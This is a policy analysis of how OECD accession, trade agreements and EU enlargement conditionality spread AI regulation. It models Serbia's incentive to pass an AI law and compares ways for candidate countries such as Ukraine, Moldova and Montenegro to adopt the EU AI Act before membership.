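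In the OECD's *Agreement on the Terms of Accession of the Republic of Costa Rica* (2020), Costa Rica accepted every OECD instrument in force and attached remarks to some of them, often with a date for finishing the work. Several chemicals instruments, for example, had deadlines at the end of 2023. Costa Rica accepted the AI Recommendation without a remark or a request for more time. This committed it to little new, because it had already adhered to the Recommendation as a non-member in May 2019.

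The same is true of several current applicants. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* lists eight applicants: Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand. Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania adhered to the AI Recommendation in 2019, before the OECD opened accession talks with them in January 2022.

Romania has gone furthest in the OECD accession process. The Digital Policy Committee adopted its opinion on Romania in November 2024 after a review that focused partly on AI governance, according to Outsourcing Today's *Romania gets the formal green light of the OECD for digital policies*. By 16 November 2026 Romania had 24 of the 25 opinions it needed (Europa FM's *Premierul Luca Niculescu, despre aderarea României la OCDE* (2026)). But as an EU member it is already under the AI Act, so its progress shows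 little about the OECD's influence on AI law. Peru would be a better test, but it had only seven of 23 approvals in June, and the Digital Policy Committee's was not among them (Andina's *Peru promotes reforms in four key economic areas for OECD accession* (2026)).

The Recommendation does touch on frontier safety. Since 2024 it has recommended mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. It also says developers and deployers should manage risk at every phase of a system's life. But it is worded in terms of "should", and it sets no computing threshold, requires no incident reports to a regulator, and imposes no fines. A country could satisfy it without passing anything like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

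### Southeast Asia, Africa and Eurasia

The 11 countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) finished negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in May 2026 and signed it in Manila on 14 November. *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement* (Ariffin, 2026) describes it as the first region-wide, legally binding agreement of its kind. It should enter into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027 (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026, *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*).

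ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement lists AI among the "emerging technologies" it covers, alongside subjects such as electronic payments and data governance (ASEAN, 2026). Members will carry out the agreement at different speeds (Cepeda, 2026). A binding treaty can still contain weak clauses, so its effect on AI will depend on whether the AI provisions use "shall" or "shall endeavour to". ASEAN's earlier AI rules, a 2024 guide to governance and ethics, are voluntary.

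African Union leaders adopted the African Continental Free Trade Area's Protocol on Digital Trade in February 2024. It takes effect once 22 states have ratified it. It includes annexes on emerging technologies and on the reasons for which a government may demand a program's source code. States join by ratifying the protocol, without the kind of review of their laws that the OECD conducts.

The Eurasian Economic Union of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan is built more like the EU. Its technical regulations for products apply directly in all five countries, and a candidate for membership has to carry out an agreed programme of measures. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2015, before there was any AI law to adopt. Members have since legislated on their own, as Kazakhstan did when it passed a national AI law in November 2025. If the Union wrote safety requirements for AI in products,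 new members could have to adopt them as part of accession.

### Trade agreements can also limit AI rules

Source code is the text of a program as its programmers write it. Software companies worry that a government will demand it as a condition of market access and then leak it to a local competitor. Many digital trade agreements therefore ban such demands in binding terms, using the word "shall".

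Article 14.17 of the CPTPP bars members from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person from another member as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using it. The UK accepted this rule when it joined. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) extends the ban to algorithms expressed in source code.

Regulators keep some room in both agreements:

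- The CPTPP ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A government can still require a company to modify its code to comply with the law.
- The USMCA lets a regulator or court obtain code and algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, if it protects them from unauthorised disclosure.
- Both have general exceptions, for example for measures necessary to protect life or privacy, and a broad exception for essential security interests. A government relying on the general exceptions may have to convince a panel that it had no reasonable, less restrictive option.

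The conflict with frontier safety duties is limited. A duty to evaluate their own models doesn't require developers to hand over any code. The EU AI Office can demand source code as part of its supervision, but not as a condition of sale. A licensing system that required every developer to deposit its code before release would be riskier, because it could breach the CPTPP and the USMCA's exception for a "specific" investigation might not cover it.

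These clauses apply less clearly to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights are not code that a programmer writes, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the ban doesn't cover them. Negotiators drafted the CPTPP clause with ordinary software in mind.

Governments have started to take the problem seriously. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code ban in World Trade Organization talks, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies. DEPA has no such ban, even though all three of its founders had accepted one in the CPTPP. ASEAN's new agreement does cover source-code protection, according to *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026).

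### Counting the clauses

As of January 2025, only about 2.5 per cent of trade agreements mentioned AI, according to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025). Inter Press Service reported that the first to do so was the 2019 agreement between China and Mauritius.

By that count, the Asia-Pacific has 14 such agreements, nine of them with provisions dedicated to AI. Those provisions typically recognise AI's importance and promote internationally aligned governance frameworks, but six of the nine agreements name no framework. The other three, the UK's agreements with Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, refer to either the OECD's AI principles or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. So the OECD's principles also spread through trade agreements, though without the accession review that gives them force.

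*TAPED*, by Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller, is the largest dataset on digital trade clauses. By September 2026 it covered more than 467 trade agreements concluded since 2000, and the researchers had coded 130 items, including provisions in annexes and side documents. They find the agreements on government websites and in databases such as the World Trade Organization's (Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller (2025), in *Codebook TAPED*). ECIPE's *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* explains that TAPED also separates enforceable provisions from unenforceable ones. For AI, that distinction matters more than the raw total.

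Some counts of "AI-relevant" clauses don't measure safety rules. Khorana and Mahate used TAPED and another database to examine 16 agreements involving 50 countries, and built an index of how broad and deep the agreements' rules are. The index scores five areas: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government, the location of computing, and domestic data infrastructure. All five affect AI companies, but an agreement could score well without imposing any duty to make a model safe.

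### What is particular to the EU

| Bloc | What a newcomer must accept | By when | Who checks | What it includes on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The whole acquis | Day of accession | Commission and member governments; EU courts after entry | The AI Act, including model duties |
| CPTPP | The existing text | Day of entry | Members' expert groups; dispute panels after entry | No AI article; a ban on demanding source code |
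| DEPA | The existing text | Day of entry | Other parties | A duty to "endeavour" to promote governance frameworks |
| OECD | All legal instruments in force | Before the invitation, with some later dates | Committees, before and after entry | A non-binding recommendation |

Blocs generally make newcomers accept existing rules. Members have little reason to renegotiate a settled agreement for one applicant, and the applicant usually wants to join more than the members want to admit it. Britain had less say over the CPTPP's text than a large economy might expect. The OECD reviews applicants' domestic law in detail, as the EU does, even though it has no market to offer in return.

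The EU has more binding law to pass on than these other blocs, and it can add more law more easily than most of them. The Eurasian Economic Union can add binding product rules in much the same way, but the trade pacts have to renegotiate their texts, and the OECD mostly issues recommendations. Only the EU requires newcomers to adopt binding safety duties for developers of the most capable models. The other blocs are held back by the lack of such a rule rather than by a weak accession process, and their members would first have to agree to bind themselves.

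## Judge whether the incentives are strong enough

A candidate country has to apply the AI Act only from the day it joins the EU, so whether it starts years earlier depends on what its government would gain and lose by doing so. Serbia had €13.6 million tied to its AI law and a deadline of December 2025, which it missed.

### The bargain as an inequality

The external incentives model weighs these gains against the costs. Two political scientists built it to explain the EU's eastern enlargement. As Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, describe it, the EU sets a condition and offers a reward. A government accepts if the reward is worth more to it than meeting the condition costs. If it refuses, the EU normally just keeps the reward back. They state the model in words, but it can be written as an inequality. A government adopts a rule when

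**(p − q) × δᵗ × R > C**

- **R** is what the reward is worth to the government. Money and market access count for more than praise, and membership, which brings large transfers and a vote on EU law, counts for most.
- **t** is the number of years until the reward arrives.
- **δ** (delta) is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each year of waiting. At 0.9, a reward ten years away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. Ministers who may lose the next election probably have a lower δ than that.
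- **p** is the chance of getting the reward if the government adopts the rule.
- **q** is the chance of getting it anyway.
- **C** is the cost of adoption: lost votes or coalition partners, resistance from people with the power to block the rule (veto players), and the staff and money needed to apply it.

The gap between p and q is the model's "credibility". A believable promise raises p and a believable threat lowers q, so the EU needs both. The model also includes "determinacy", which is how clear the EU's demand is. Determinacy affects p, because a government that cannot tell what will count as compliance may pass the wrong law and get nothing.

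C can be negative when a government wants a reform for its own reasons and uses the EU as cover against opponents at home. It would adopt the rule even without a reward, so the EU's offer explains little about the adoption.

### What would point to another explanation

Two rival explanations for why governments adopt EU rules don't involve a reward. Under social learning, a government adopts a rule because the EU persuades it that the rule is right. *EU Accession Norms and Incentives* (2019) defines lesson-drawing as a government adopting EU rules without incentives because people at home are dissatisfied with the status quo. For example, a country might pass an AI law after a scandal over a welfare algorithm and use the EU's text because it is the most readily available.

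The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When the law appears | What it copies | If the reward disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| External incentives | Shortly before a deadline, a payment or a step in the talks | What the condition names and little else | Work slows or stops |
| Social learning | After long contact between officials, with or without a deadline | Also parts that nobody asked for | The law stays, and officials apply it |
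| Lesson-drawing | After a failure or scandal at home | A selection, perhaps from several countries | The law stays while it solves the problem |

The last column is the most useful because governments rarely admit that they passed a law for money, but what it records takes the longest to observe.

Persuasion tends to matter where the EU has little else to offer. Schimmelfennig, in *Europeanisation Beyond the Member States*, compared the EU's relations with five groups of countries, from near-members to distant regions. He found that the EU's influence depended most on its market power and on binding EU-level regulation. Without them, the EU could only try to socialise other governments into its way of doing things.

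### How well the model has predicted

*Governance by conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) reports on an international project that compared case studies from Central and Eastern Europe. Governments there adopted EU rules selectively until the EU offered membership, after which the conditions for joining became their main reason for adopting them. Persuasion and lesson-drawing mattered mostly where there were no accession conditions. How much complying would hurt a government politically at home affected its response to demands about democracy. It mattered much less for ordinary policy rules, where the clarity of the demand was more important. The AI Act is mostly an ordinary policy rule, so on this evidence fierce opposition at home should seldom stop a candidate from copying it.

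The Western Balkans and Türkiye are a better test of what happens when the promise of membership weakens than the ten post-communist states in that enlargement, all of which joined. In their 2017 review of other researchers' work, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier judged that the reward was as large as before and the threat of exclusion as believable, but that the promise had weakened. By autumn 2015, 51 per cent of people surveyed in the EU opposed further enlargement. Compliance was lower, as the model implies, although adopting the rules was also harder.

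North Macedonia gives the clearest evidence, because its compliance rose and fell with its prospects of joining the EU. It passed laws eagerly after becoming a candidate in 2005. Greece, which objected to the country's name, then blocked its accession talks, and lawmaking slowed from about 2010. It picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a settlement of the name dispute looked possible.

The model has also been wrong about how well new members would follow EU law after joining. Most of them kept to single-market law better than most older members did, judging by the formal warnings that the Commission issued between 2008 and 2015. Poland was the main exception. Under the model, new members should have grown lax, because the EU can no longer withhold membership once a state has joined. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call the new members' record puzzling. One study they cite found that new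 members did better if they had built specialised offices for applying EU law before they joined.

**Statistical studies** broadly agree about membership and disagree about much else. Baysan, in *Taking Signals Seriously*, reviews several of them:

- Schimmelfennig and Scholtz followed 36 countries from 1988 to 2000 and found that an offer of membership did far more for political reform than association or partnership.
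- Hille and Knill studied 13 candidates from 1999 to 2003 and found that capable bureaucracies adopted more EU law.
- Toshkov traced 119 EU directives and found that candidates were more likely to adopt internal-market laws than environmental ones.

Böhmelt and Freyburg (2013), in *The temporal dimension of the credibility of EU conditionality*, examined 16 candidates between 1998 and 2009. They gave each country a credibility score that rose with each stage of the process, from 0 before candidacy to 0.75 at accession. Compliance rose with the score, but countries with stronger bureaucracies complied less, the opposite of what Hille and Knill had found. Baysan used the same countries and years and added the signals that France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent about each candidate. Support from these three was also associated with wider adoption of EU law, but official steps in the process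 had the larger effect.

This work has two weaknesses. First, countries that comply move on to later stages, so a high stage may be a result of compliance rather than its cause. Second, researchers derive the compliance scores from the Commission's yearly reports, which they convert into marks from 0 to 3 for each policy field, so the EU both sets the requirements and judges whether countries meet them.

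Böhmelt and Freyburg (2017), in *Forecasting candidate states' compliance with EU accession rules, 2017–2050*, used mainly social and demographic trends to estimate when five candidates would be able to comply with EU law. They expected only North Macedonia to be ready by 2023 and thought Albania might struggle to comply before 2050. North Macedonia has still not opened a negotiating chapter, while Albania is already closing them. The forecast left out willingness and politics, which seem to have mattered more than ability.

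**The eastern neighbours** had a weaker offer for most of this period, and none of them was a candidate before June 2022. *The External Incentives Model Embedded* (Buscaneanu and Li, 2023) combined case comparisons with panel data (repeated observations of the same countries over time) for Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. It split C into regulatory costs (the cost of adopting EU policy rules) and transformation costs (the cost of becoming more democratic). Democracy was weaker where transformation costs were higher. *"Ends" that Do Not End* (2023), a summary on the website of Buscaneanu's university, TU Dresden, attributes much of that cost to informal institutions, which change very slowly. The finding supports the model, but it concerns democracy, so it is weak evidence about technical laws such as the AI Act.

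*Reform Without Transformation* (2025) compares **the six Western Balkan states** using Commission reports and economic indicators. It rates reform in Montenegro and Albania as real but fragile, and elsewhere as partial or at risk of reversal. It attributes these results to a weak promise of membership, demands muddied by bilateral disputes, and how much elites who live off patronage stand to lose. The comparison is qualitative, and the laggards have both a less credible promise and elites with more to lose, so it cannot separate the two factors very well. It does show that laws on paper are often fairly close to the EU's but harder to apply, which matters for AI rules.

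**The war in Ukraine** has complicated the model. According to *Reform Without Transformation*, Mesarovich and Schumacher's *Beyond external incentives* (2025) argues that the model focuses too much on single procedural moments and formal conditions, and neglects the link between security and democracy. Schimmelfennig himself, in 2025 work on "geopolitical enlargement", argues that security motives make the EU's promise of membership more believable and its threat to withhold membership less so. In the inequality, p rises because the EU wants the country in, and q rises because the EU might admit it regardless. A government responds to the gap between p and q, so a more eager EU can have less influence over what the candidate does.

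Georgia is an awkward case for the model because it turned away from the EU soon after becoming a candidate. Kakhishvili's *When External Incentives Fail* links this to political will. Analysts can fit the model to Georgia by setting C very high for a government that sees EU conditions as a threat to its hold on power, but C does not predict much if they can adjust it after the event.

### What Serbia gets for an AI law

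The EU's Reform and Growth Facility offers six Western Balkan governments up to €6 billion in loans and grants between 2024 and 2027. Each government agrees a Reform Agenda, which lists the steps it will take, the date each is due and the amount each will earn. The Commission releases the money for a step only after judging it complete. Serbia's share is €1.586 billion, of which €1.131 billion is loans and €455 million is grants.

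The best account of how Serbia has done is the *First Independent Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026), which uses evidence up to 31 March 2026. It comes from the Intersectoral Working Group of the National Convention on the European Union (NCEU), the umbrella body for Serbian civil society in the accession process.

Thirty-seven steps were due by the end of 2025. The Commission had approved three of them. The monitors assessed the other 34 and judged that six had been achieved and 28 had not. They count even a nearly complete step as missed.

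The Commission's first payment decision, on 12 January 2026, covered seven steps from December 2024 and approved three, worth €61.1 million. After deducting part of an earlier advance, it released €56.5 million. Only €26.3 million of that went to the Serbian treasury, as loans, and the rest to a fund for infrastructure projects. The advance, about €111 million, had required no reforms.

The AI step is worth €13,587,623.37. It required Serbia to adopt a law on artificial intelligence by December 2025, "based on a high-risk approach" and "with the necessary enforcement structures in place". The science ministry was responsible.

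The ministry's drafting group dates from 2024 and grew to 45 members, two of them from civil society, without an open call. It suspended its work after parliament elected a new government in April 2025. At a Reform Agenda meeting with the EU and civil society on 1 December 2025, the month the law was due, officials announced that the work would start afresh. In January 2026, two civil-society organisations received invitations to a new group. When the monitors finished their report, they could find no public confirmation that this group existed, and the government had not published a draft.

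The subject came back at a meeting about EU money, which favours external incentives over the rival explanations for the restart. The suspension is harder to explain, because the monitors report no party, ministry or industry that opposed the law, and other digital laws were also late. The Intersectoral Working Group's *First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026) describes a pattern of advanced drafts missing the deadline to reach parliament.

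Two other digital steps carried the same price of €13.6 million:

- The government adopted rules on the security of 5G networks in February 2025, and the Commission paid. They needed only a government decree.
- Parliament passed an information-security law in October 2025, thirty months after the ministry set up the drafting group. The monitors still judged the step missed, because the law had to be "fully aligned" with an EU directive and its penalties were not.

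The reward was the same, so the difference was the amount of work. There were about sixteen months between the formal decision to set up the AI law's drafting group and the deadline, and the suspension took up more than seven of them.

### Put the numbers in

Start with the payment, at its full face value of €13.6 million. The first payment decision came about a year after the steps it covered were due, so t is 1. The other values are assumptions:

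- δ is 0.9.
- p is 0.8. The wording of the step is loose, and the Commission can withhold all money over democracy and the rule of law even if the AI law is perfect. The monitors concluded that Serbia does not meet that precondition.
- q is 0, because Serbia gets nothing for a law it never passes.

The left side is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 13.6, or €9.8 million.

For C, suppose the law needs a supervisory office of 20 people, the size the Reform Agenda required for information security, at €40,000 a person each year. That costs €0.8 million a year, or €8 million in total with later years discounted at the same rate. The payment is just enough to cover this total.

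The payment is also worth less than its face value, because only about €3.9 million of it is a grant. The remaining €9.7 million is cheap credit that Serbia has to repay. If the credit is worth a third of its face value, R falls to about €7.1 million and the left side to €5.1 million, which no longer covers the cost. Serbia's fuel duties normally bring in as much as the full €13.6 million payment every two and a half days.

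Serbia does not lose the money by missing the deadline, because it has a grace period. After the Commission first rejects a step, the country has 12 months to finish it, or 24 for steps from December 2024. For another step, due in December 2025, the monitors say the grace period ends on 31 December 2026, but counting from the Commission's rejection could extend it into 2027. After the grace period, the Commission can cut the money for good. Any remaining money lapses on **31 December 2028**, the final date for every step.

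A government deciding in late 2025 was therefore choosing whether to adopt the law that year or the next. Waiting a year cost Serbia about €1 million, a tenth of €9.8 million, and saved it €0.8 million in running costs. Those amounts nearly cancel out, and adopting the law would also have taken a minister's time in a year of mass protests, so Serbia could miss the date even if it had no objection to the law.

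Membership is a far bigger reward. Suppose it is ten years away and worth €10 billion to Serbia, a made-up figure a little over six times the country's allocation from the facility. If passing an AI law raised the chance of joining by one percentage point, the left side would be about €35 million, several times the cost, but it would be zero if the law made no difference to that chance.

| Reward | R (€ million) | p − q | t (years) | Left side (€ million) | Covers C of €8 million? |
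|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia's AI payment at face value | 13.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 9.8 | Barely |
| The same payment, loans counted at a third | 7.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 5.1 | No |
| Membership in ten years, law adds one point | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 35 | Yes |
| Membership in ten years, law adds nothing | 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 | No |
| Membership in four years, law adds one point | 10,000 | 0.01 | 4 | 66 | Yes |

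The result depends mainly on p − q for membership, the amount by which the law raises the chance of joining. A quarter of a percentage point would be enough to justify the law, even if membership were ten years away. If the law doesn't raise the chance at all, a larger reward or an earlier accession date wouldn't strengthen the incentive. Doubling the AI payment would improve the odds, but by much less than a small increase in p − q.

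For Serbia, the term is probably close to zero. Serbia has not opened or closed any negotiating chapters since the war in Ukraine began. Its refusal to join sanctions against Russia, its dispute with Kosovo and the state of its courts and media are holding it back, and an AI law would change none of these. Serbia could also pass the law much later and still have it in place by the time it joins.

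### A nearer date helps only if the law still counts

*Reform Without Transformation* puts Albania's income per head at 37 per cent of the EU average, against 51 per cent for Serbia. Yet Albania opened every chapter in just over a year, and its government wants to finish the talks by the end of 2027 and join by 2030. With membership four years away instead of ten, the same one-point effect is worth nearly twice as much. More importantly, an AI law could plausibly have that effect. By July 2026 Albania had not closed chapter 10, which covers digital law, so the EU could still make an AI law, or a working AI authority, a condition for closing it.

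Montenegro's date is even nearer, and its record fits the model well. It had provisionally closed seven chapters by June 2025 and 25 by November 2026. Its income, at 54 per cent of the EU average, is similar to Serbia's, and so is its lukewarm public support for the EU, at 39 per cent compared with Serbia's 34. But Montenegro closed chapter 10 too early to need an AI law, so its credible reward no longer depends on passing one. Serbia has a payment that does depend on an AI law, but it is small and easy to postpone.

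Even Serbia's payment gives it no incentive to impose duties on the developers of the most capable models. The condition requires a "high-risk approach" and does not mention general-purpose models, so Serbia could earn the full €13.6 million with a law that leaves out Article 55. Copying the article would be little burden, since Serbia has no known developer for it to bind. Both sides of the inequality are therefore close to zero, so the model gives no firm prediction and the choice falls to whoever drafts the law.

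## Choose how to copy a regulation before membership

Drafters of a candidate country's AI law have little guidance. Older EU law consists largely of directives, which set a goal and leave each state to write its own law to meet it. Candidates have decades of practice with those. The AI Act is a regulation, so a candidate must prepare to apply a text that has no legal force there until it joins.

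*Transposing the EU Digital Acquis* (Krivokapić and Muftić, 2026), a June paper from the digital-rights group SHARE Foundation, reports that the EU has issued no official guidance on how candidate countries should prepare. The EU designed its negotiating chapters when directives were still the norm, and it has since adopted more than thirty major digital acts. Its workshops for candidates' officials have discussed the problem but haven't settled what a candidate should do.

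In October 2026 Montenegro's European affairs ministry presented its own guide to transposing, taking over and implementing EU law, as Portal Analitika reported in *MEP predstavilo Vodič za prenošenje, preuzimanje i sprovođenje propisa Evropske unije* (2026). The guide is mainly for the ministries that draft laws and by-laws.

### Four ways to copy, and what each costs

The simplest method is to paste the EU wording into a national law, which Krivokapić and Muftić call **transposition**. The result is easy to check because Montenegro's drafters already have to file a table comparing each draft with the corresponding EU act, according to the Government of Montenegro's *Harmonisation of legislation with the EU acquis*.

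But much of the AI Act makes no sense outside the EU. Article 55 requires model providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which has no powers in Montenegro or Ukraine. A copy also goes out of date whenever the EU amends the original. And because EU law doesn't allow a member state to re-enact a regulation as national law, the country would have to repeal most of its copy on joining.

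Under **pre-formulation**, the national law imposes the same obligations in the country's own legal terms. Drafters can leave out the parts that depend on EU bodies and keep words that local judges know. But the copy is harder to check, and a ministry under pressure from an industry can weaken a duty while appearing to rephrase it. Krivokapić and Muftić say this flexibility must not be used to dilute the original or serve unrelated political aims.

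**Referencing** means that a short national law points to the EU text, often in an annex. This is reportedly rare and hard to do, partly because of national constitutions. If the reference follows every later EU amendment, parliament gives the EU part of its law-making power before the country has a vote there. If it points only to the 2024 text, it goes out of date as quickly as a law that copies the text.

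The fourth method is the **stand-by act**, which parliament passes before membership and takes effect on the day of accession. It can be short because the regulation then applies directly, so the national law only has to name the authorities, set the penalties and lay down procedures.

Some existing members have done this with little legislation. Denmark's law of May 2025 named its digital agency, data protection authority and court administration as the responsible authorities, while Lithuania amended two existing laws. Both examples come from *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчої регламентації використання технологій штучного інтелекту в державах світу* (2026), a survey by the Ukrainian parliament's research service. A candidate country could pass a similar law now with a delayed start date.

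A stand-by act has no effect until accession. Before then, a job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool has no new rights, and the future supervisor has no cases to learn from.

A government can combine these methods in one law. Montenegro's data protection law of September 2026 follows the GDPR closely, in places clause for clause, but a few of its rules on sending data abroad take effect only when the country joins the EU (Rijo, *Firms face up to 4% turnover fines under Montenegro's new data law*, 2026).

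A candidate could also adopt EU rules through an agreement with the EU. Krivokapić and Muftić propose that the EU sign agreements with individual Western Balkan countries to bring them into its digital rules, including those on AI, before membership. Their model is mobile roaming, on which the Commission recommended such agreements in 2026. The EU could suspend the benefits if a country stopped keeping up with its rules. Countries that now copy the rules voluntarily would then have a treaty duty to follow them, but the EU has so far offered no such agreement on AI.

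### Sort the law by who enforces it

Krivokapić and Muftić choose between the methods by looking first at who will enforce the law after accession. They put EU digital laws into three main groups:

- National authorities enforce laws such as the GDPR. EU bodies mostly coordinate them and keep their interpretations consistent.
- National authorities and the Commission share the enforcement of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
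- The Commission enforces laws such as the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, almost alone.

The AI Act is one of the shared laws because national bodies supervise most AI systems while the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models. This split depends on the type of actor, not its location, so after accession a Montenegrin authority would not supervise a general-purpose model provider, even one headquartered in Podgorica.

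They then ask how important the law is to the country and how soon the country expects to join. Their matrix combines the answers:

| Who enforces the law | Near accession | Distant accession |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities (GDPR) | Copy the full substance into national law | The same |
| National authorities and the Commission (AI Act, Digital Services Act) | Stand-by acts; prepare the institutions | Map the gaps and set up institutions; then a temporary framework law or selected duties |
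| Almost only the Commission (Digital Markets Act) | Minimal alignment | Adjust existing sector laws |

The matrix also lists laws on financial and cyber resilience as ones to copy early in any country, because their benefits don't depend on membership.

Montenegro and Albania are the near applicants. For the AI Act, the advice to them comes down to four steps:

1. Remove national rules that contradict the Act.
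2. Choose the authority that will supervise AI, and give it staff and procedures.
3. Pass a stand-by act that takes effect on accession.
4. Leave out the functions that the Commission will take over.

North Macedonia, like Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo, is an applicant still far from EU membership. A stand-by act there could take a decade to come into force, and nobody could say when it would. The country should therefore first work out which duties its law lacks and which body could enforce them, since a new law can overload an office that is still struggling with the previous one. It could then pass a temporary law or add selected duties to its banking, health or employment laws.

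Krivokapić and Muftić put Ukraine and Moldova in a middle group, politically close to the EU but short of institutional capacity. For this group, they recommend copying the most urgent parts now and using stand-by acts for the rest. Neither column of the matrix covers this group, so the two governments have to work out the mixture themselves.

The other weakness of the matrix is that it treats the AI Act as one item. In practice, only the Commission enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, so by the same logic that chapter belongs in the bottom row, where the advice to an applicant close to joining is minimal alignment. A government that followed this advice would not copy Article 55 before accession, but the article would still apply there from the day it joined, without a national law.

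Until then, the omission matters only if someone in the country trains a very large model. Ukraine comes closest among the candidates. Its digital ministry backs a national language model, and dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* (2026) links to a report that closed testing of the Ukrainian model Syayvo has begun. A national-language model is unlikely to come near the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

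### Ukraine: guidance first, law by 2028

Ukraine's approach is "bottom-up". The digital ministry starts with general and sector guidelines and ends with a law similar to the AI Act, according to AmCham Ukraine's *Online Media & Communication Committee Meeting with Olha Kozub* (2025). So far the ministry has published a roadmap, a White Paper and 11 recommendations on using AI safely. It also runs a sandbox, where firms test products with expert help. In its first year the sandbox received 90 applications, and 15 products passed an audit by 23 experts. Fourteen technology companies, including Grammarly, have formed an organisation for ethical AI. All these figures are from dev.ua.

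The law is at the drafting stage, and the ministry wants a working group attached to the parliament's digital committee to write the bill during 2026. The group has more than 100 members, including MPs, officials and foreign experts, and has discussed how to prepare a future regulator, according to Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework*.

One full draft, *Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»* (2026), was already online in May 2026. Its opening article covers providers of both AI systems and general-purpose models. The draft appeared before the working group had finished, so the bill that reaches parliament may differ a good deal. Still, it shows that at least some Ukrainian drafters want to copy the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which the SHARE Foundation's paper would leave to Brussels.

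The government's own deadline is December 2028. Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, explained it to the digital committee on 30 June 2026 (Верховна Рада України, *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації*, 2026). The date comes from the national programme for adopting EU law, which the government approved on 1 April. Kachka said that finishing sooner would be good. Another official said that Ukraine could pass a law earlier but also needed time to create the supervising body and to recruit and train staff. The government would like a single digital regulator, based on the existing telecoms regulator, and may add AI to its tasks.

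Ukraine has a chapter 10 benchmark that names AI, which Montenegro never had. This benchmark, the first of the chapter's two, requires Ukraine to align its laws with the acquis in a list of fields. The second requires it to show that it has the administrative capacity to apply those laws. According to Kachka, the EU's requirements generally fall into three kinds: aligned laws, working institutions and a track record. A pure stand-by act is therefore risky for Ukraine, because a supervisor can't build a track record with a law that isn't in force.

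The timetable is tight as well. In Kachka's realistic scenario, Ukraine closes its chapters and signs an accession treaty in 2028, then joins in 2030. He also named chapter 10 as one that Ukraine could close quickly. If the EU insists on an AI law and a working regulator before closing that chapter, a law passed in December 2028 would be too late. Either Ukraine will have to move faster than its programme requires, or the EU will have to accept a draft and a plan, as it in effect did for Montenegro.

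### Moldova, Montenegro, Albania and North Macedonia

**Moldova** set itself an earlier target and wants to complete most of the legal and institutional preparation between 2025 and 2027, Ciobanu writes in *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence*. It has no AI law yet, but the government published a White Paper in October 2024 and is preparing a national AI programme for 2026–2030. In April 2026 it set up an inter-ministry council that has to choose a supervisory authority. AI was also among the priorities at a June 2026 meeting on chapter 10 with business representatives, according to FIA's *Meeting of WG 8 "iCouncil"* (2026). The end of 2027 looks optimistic, because Moldova still had no coordinating body at the start of 2026.

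Moldova and Ukraine now have observer seats on the AI Board, like Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Ukraine asked for observer status on the Board and its subgroups in March 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Ukraine asks to join EU AI policy coordinating body*, 2025) and attended its first meeting on 24 October 2025 (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Ukraine joins the European AI Board*, 2025). Moldova became an observer at the Board's eighth meeting, in June 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*). The seat is useful to a country copying a law that is still changing, because its officials can hear about problems with the text before the EU amends it.

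**Montenegro** has no public AI bill. In June 2026 its public administration minister, Maraš Dukaj, announced that the country's entire legal framework for digitalisation now matched EU law, as Dan reported in *Dukaj* (2026). He was reporting on a commitment under Montenegro's Reform Agenda, so he presumably meant only the laws it covers. Because accession is near and chapter 10 is provisionally closed, Montenegro can reasonably pass a stand-by act instead of a full AI law. It would still need to choose and staff an authority, which takes longer than passing the act.

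**Albania** has less room to choose than Montenegro had. Chapter 10 was still open for Albania in July 2026, so the EU can ask it for more than it asked of Montenegro. Bojadzievska, Cabacenco and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework* that Albania, Moldova, North Macedonia and Ukraine had made good progress on data protection but were at an early stage of aligning with the AI Act.

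**North Macedonia** had no AI law and no AI strategy in September 2025, although a state innovation fund had begun work on a strategy in 2021, according to Brown (2025), in *Aligning North Macedonia's AI Policy with the EU*. Its 2020 data protection law applies to some AI systems because it covers profiling and automated decisions, but it has no risk classes or conformity assessment. Brown recommends a dedicated AI law rather than amendments to the data protection law. The obvious supervisor, the data protection agency, is short of staff, money and equipment, so the SHARE Foundation's reasoning would suggest strengthening the agency before passing the law.

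### What an early copy would have cost

None of these five countries had copied the AI Act's high-risk rules when the EU postponed them in July 2026, so none had to amend a law.

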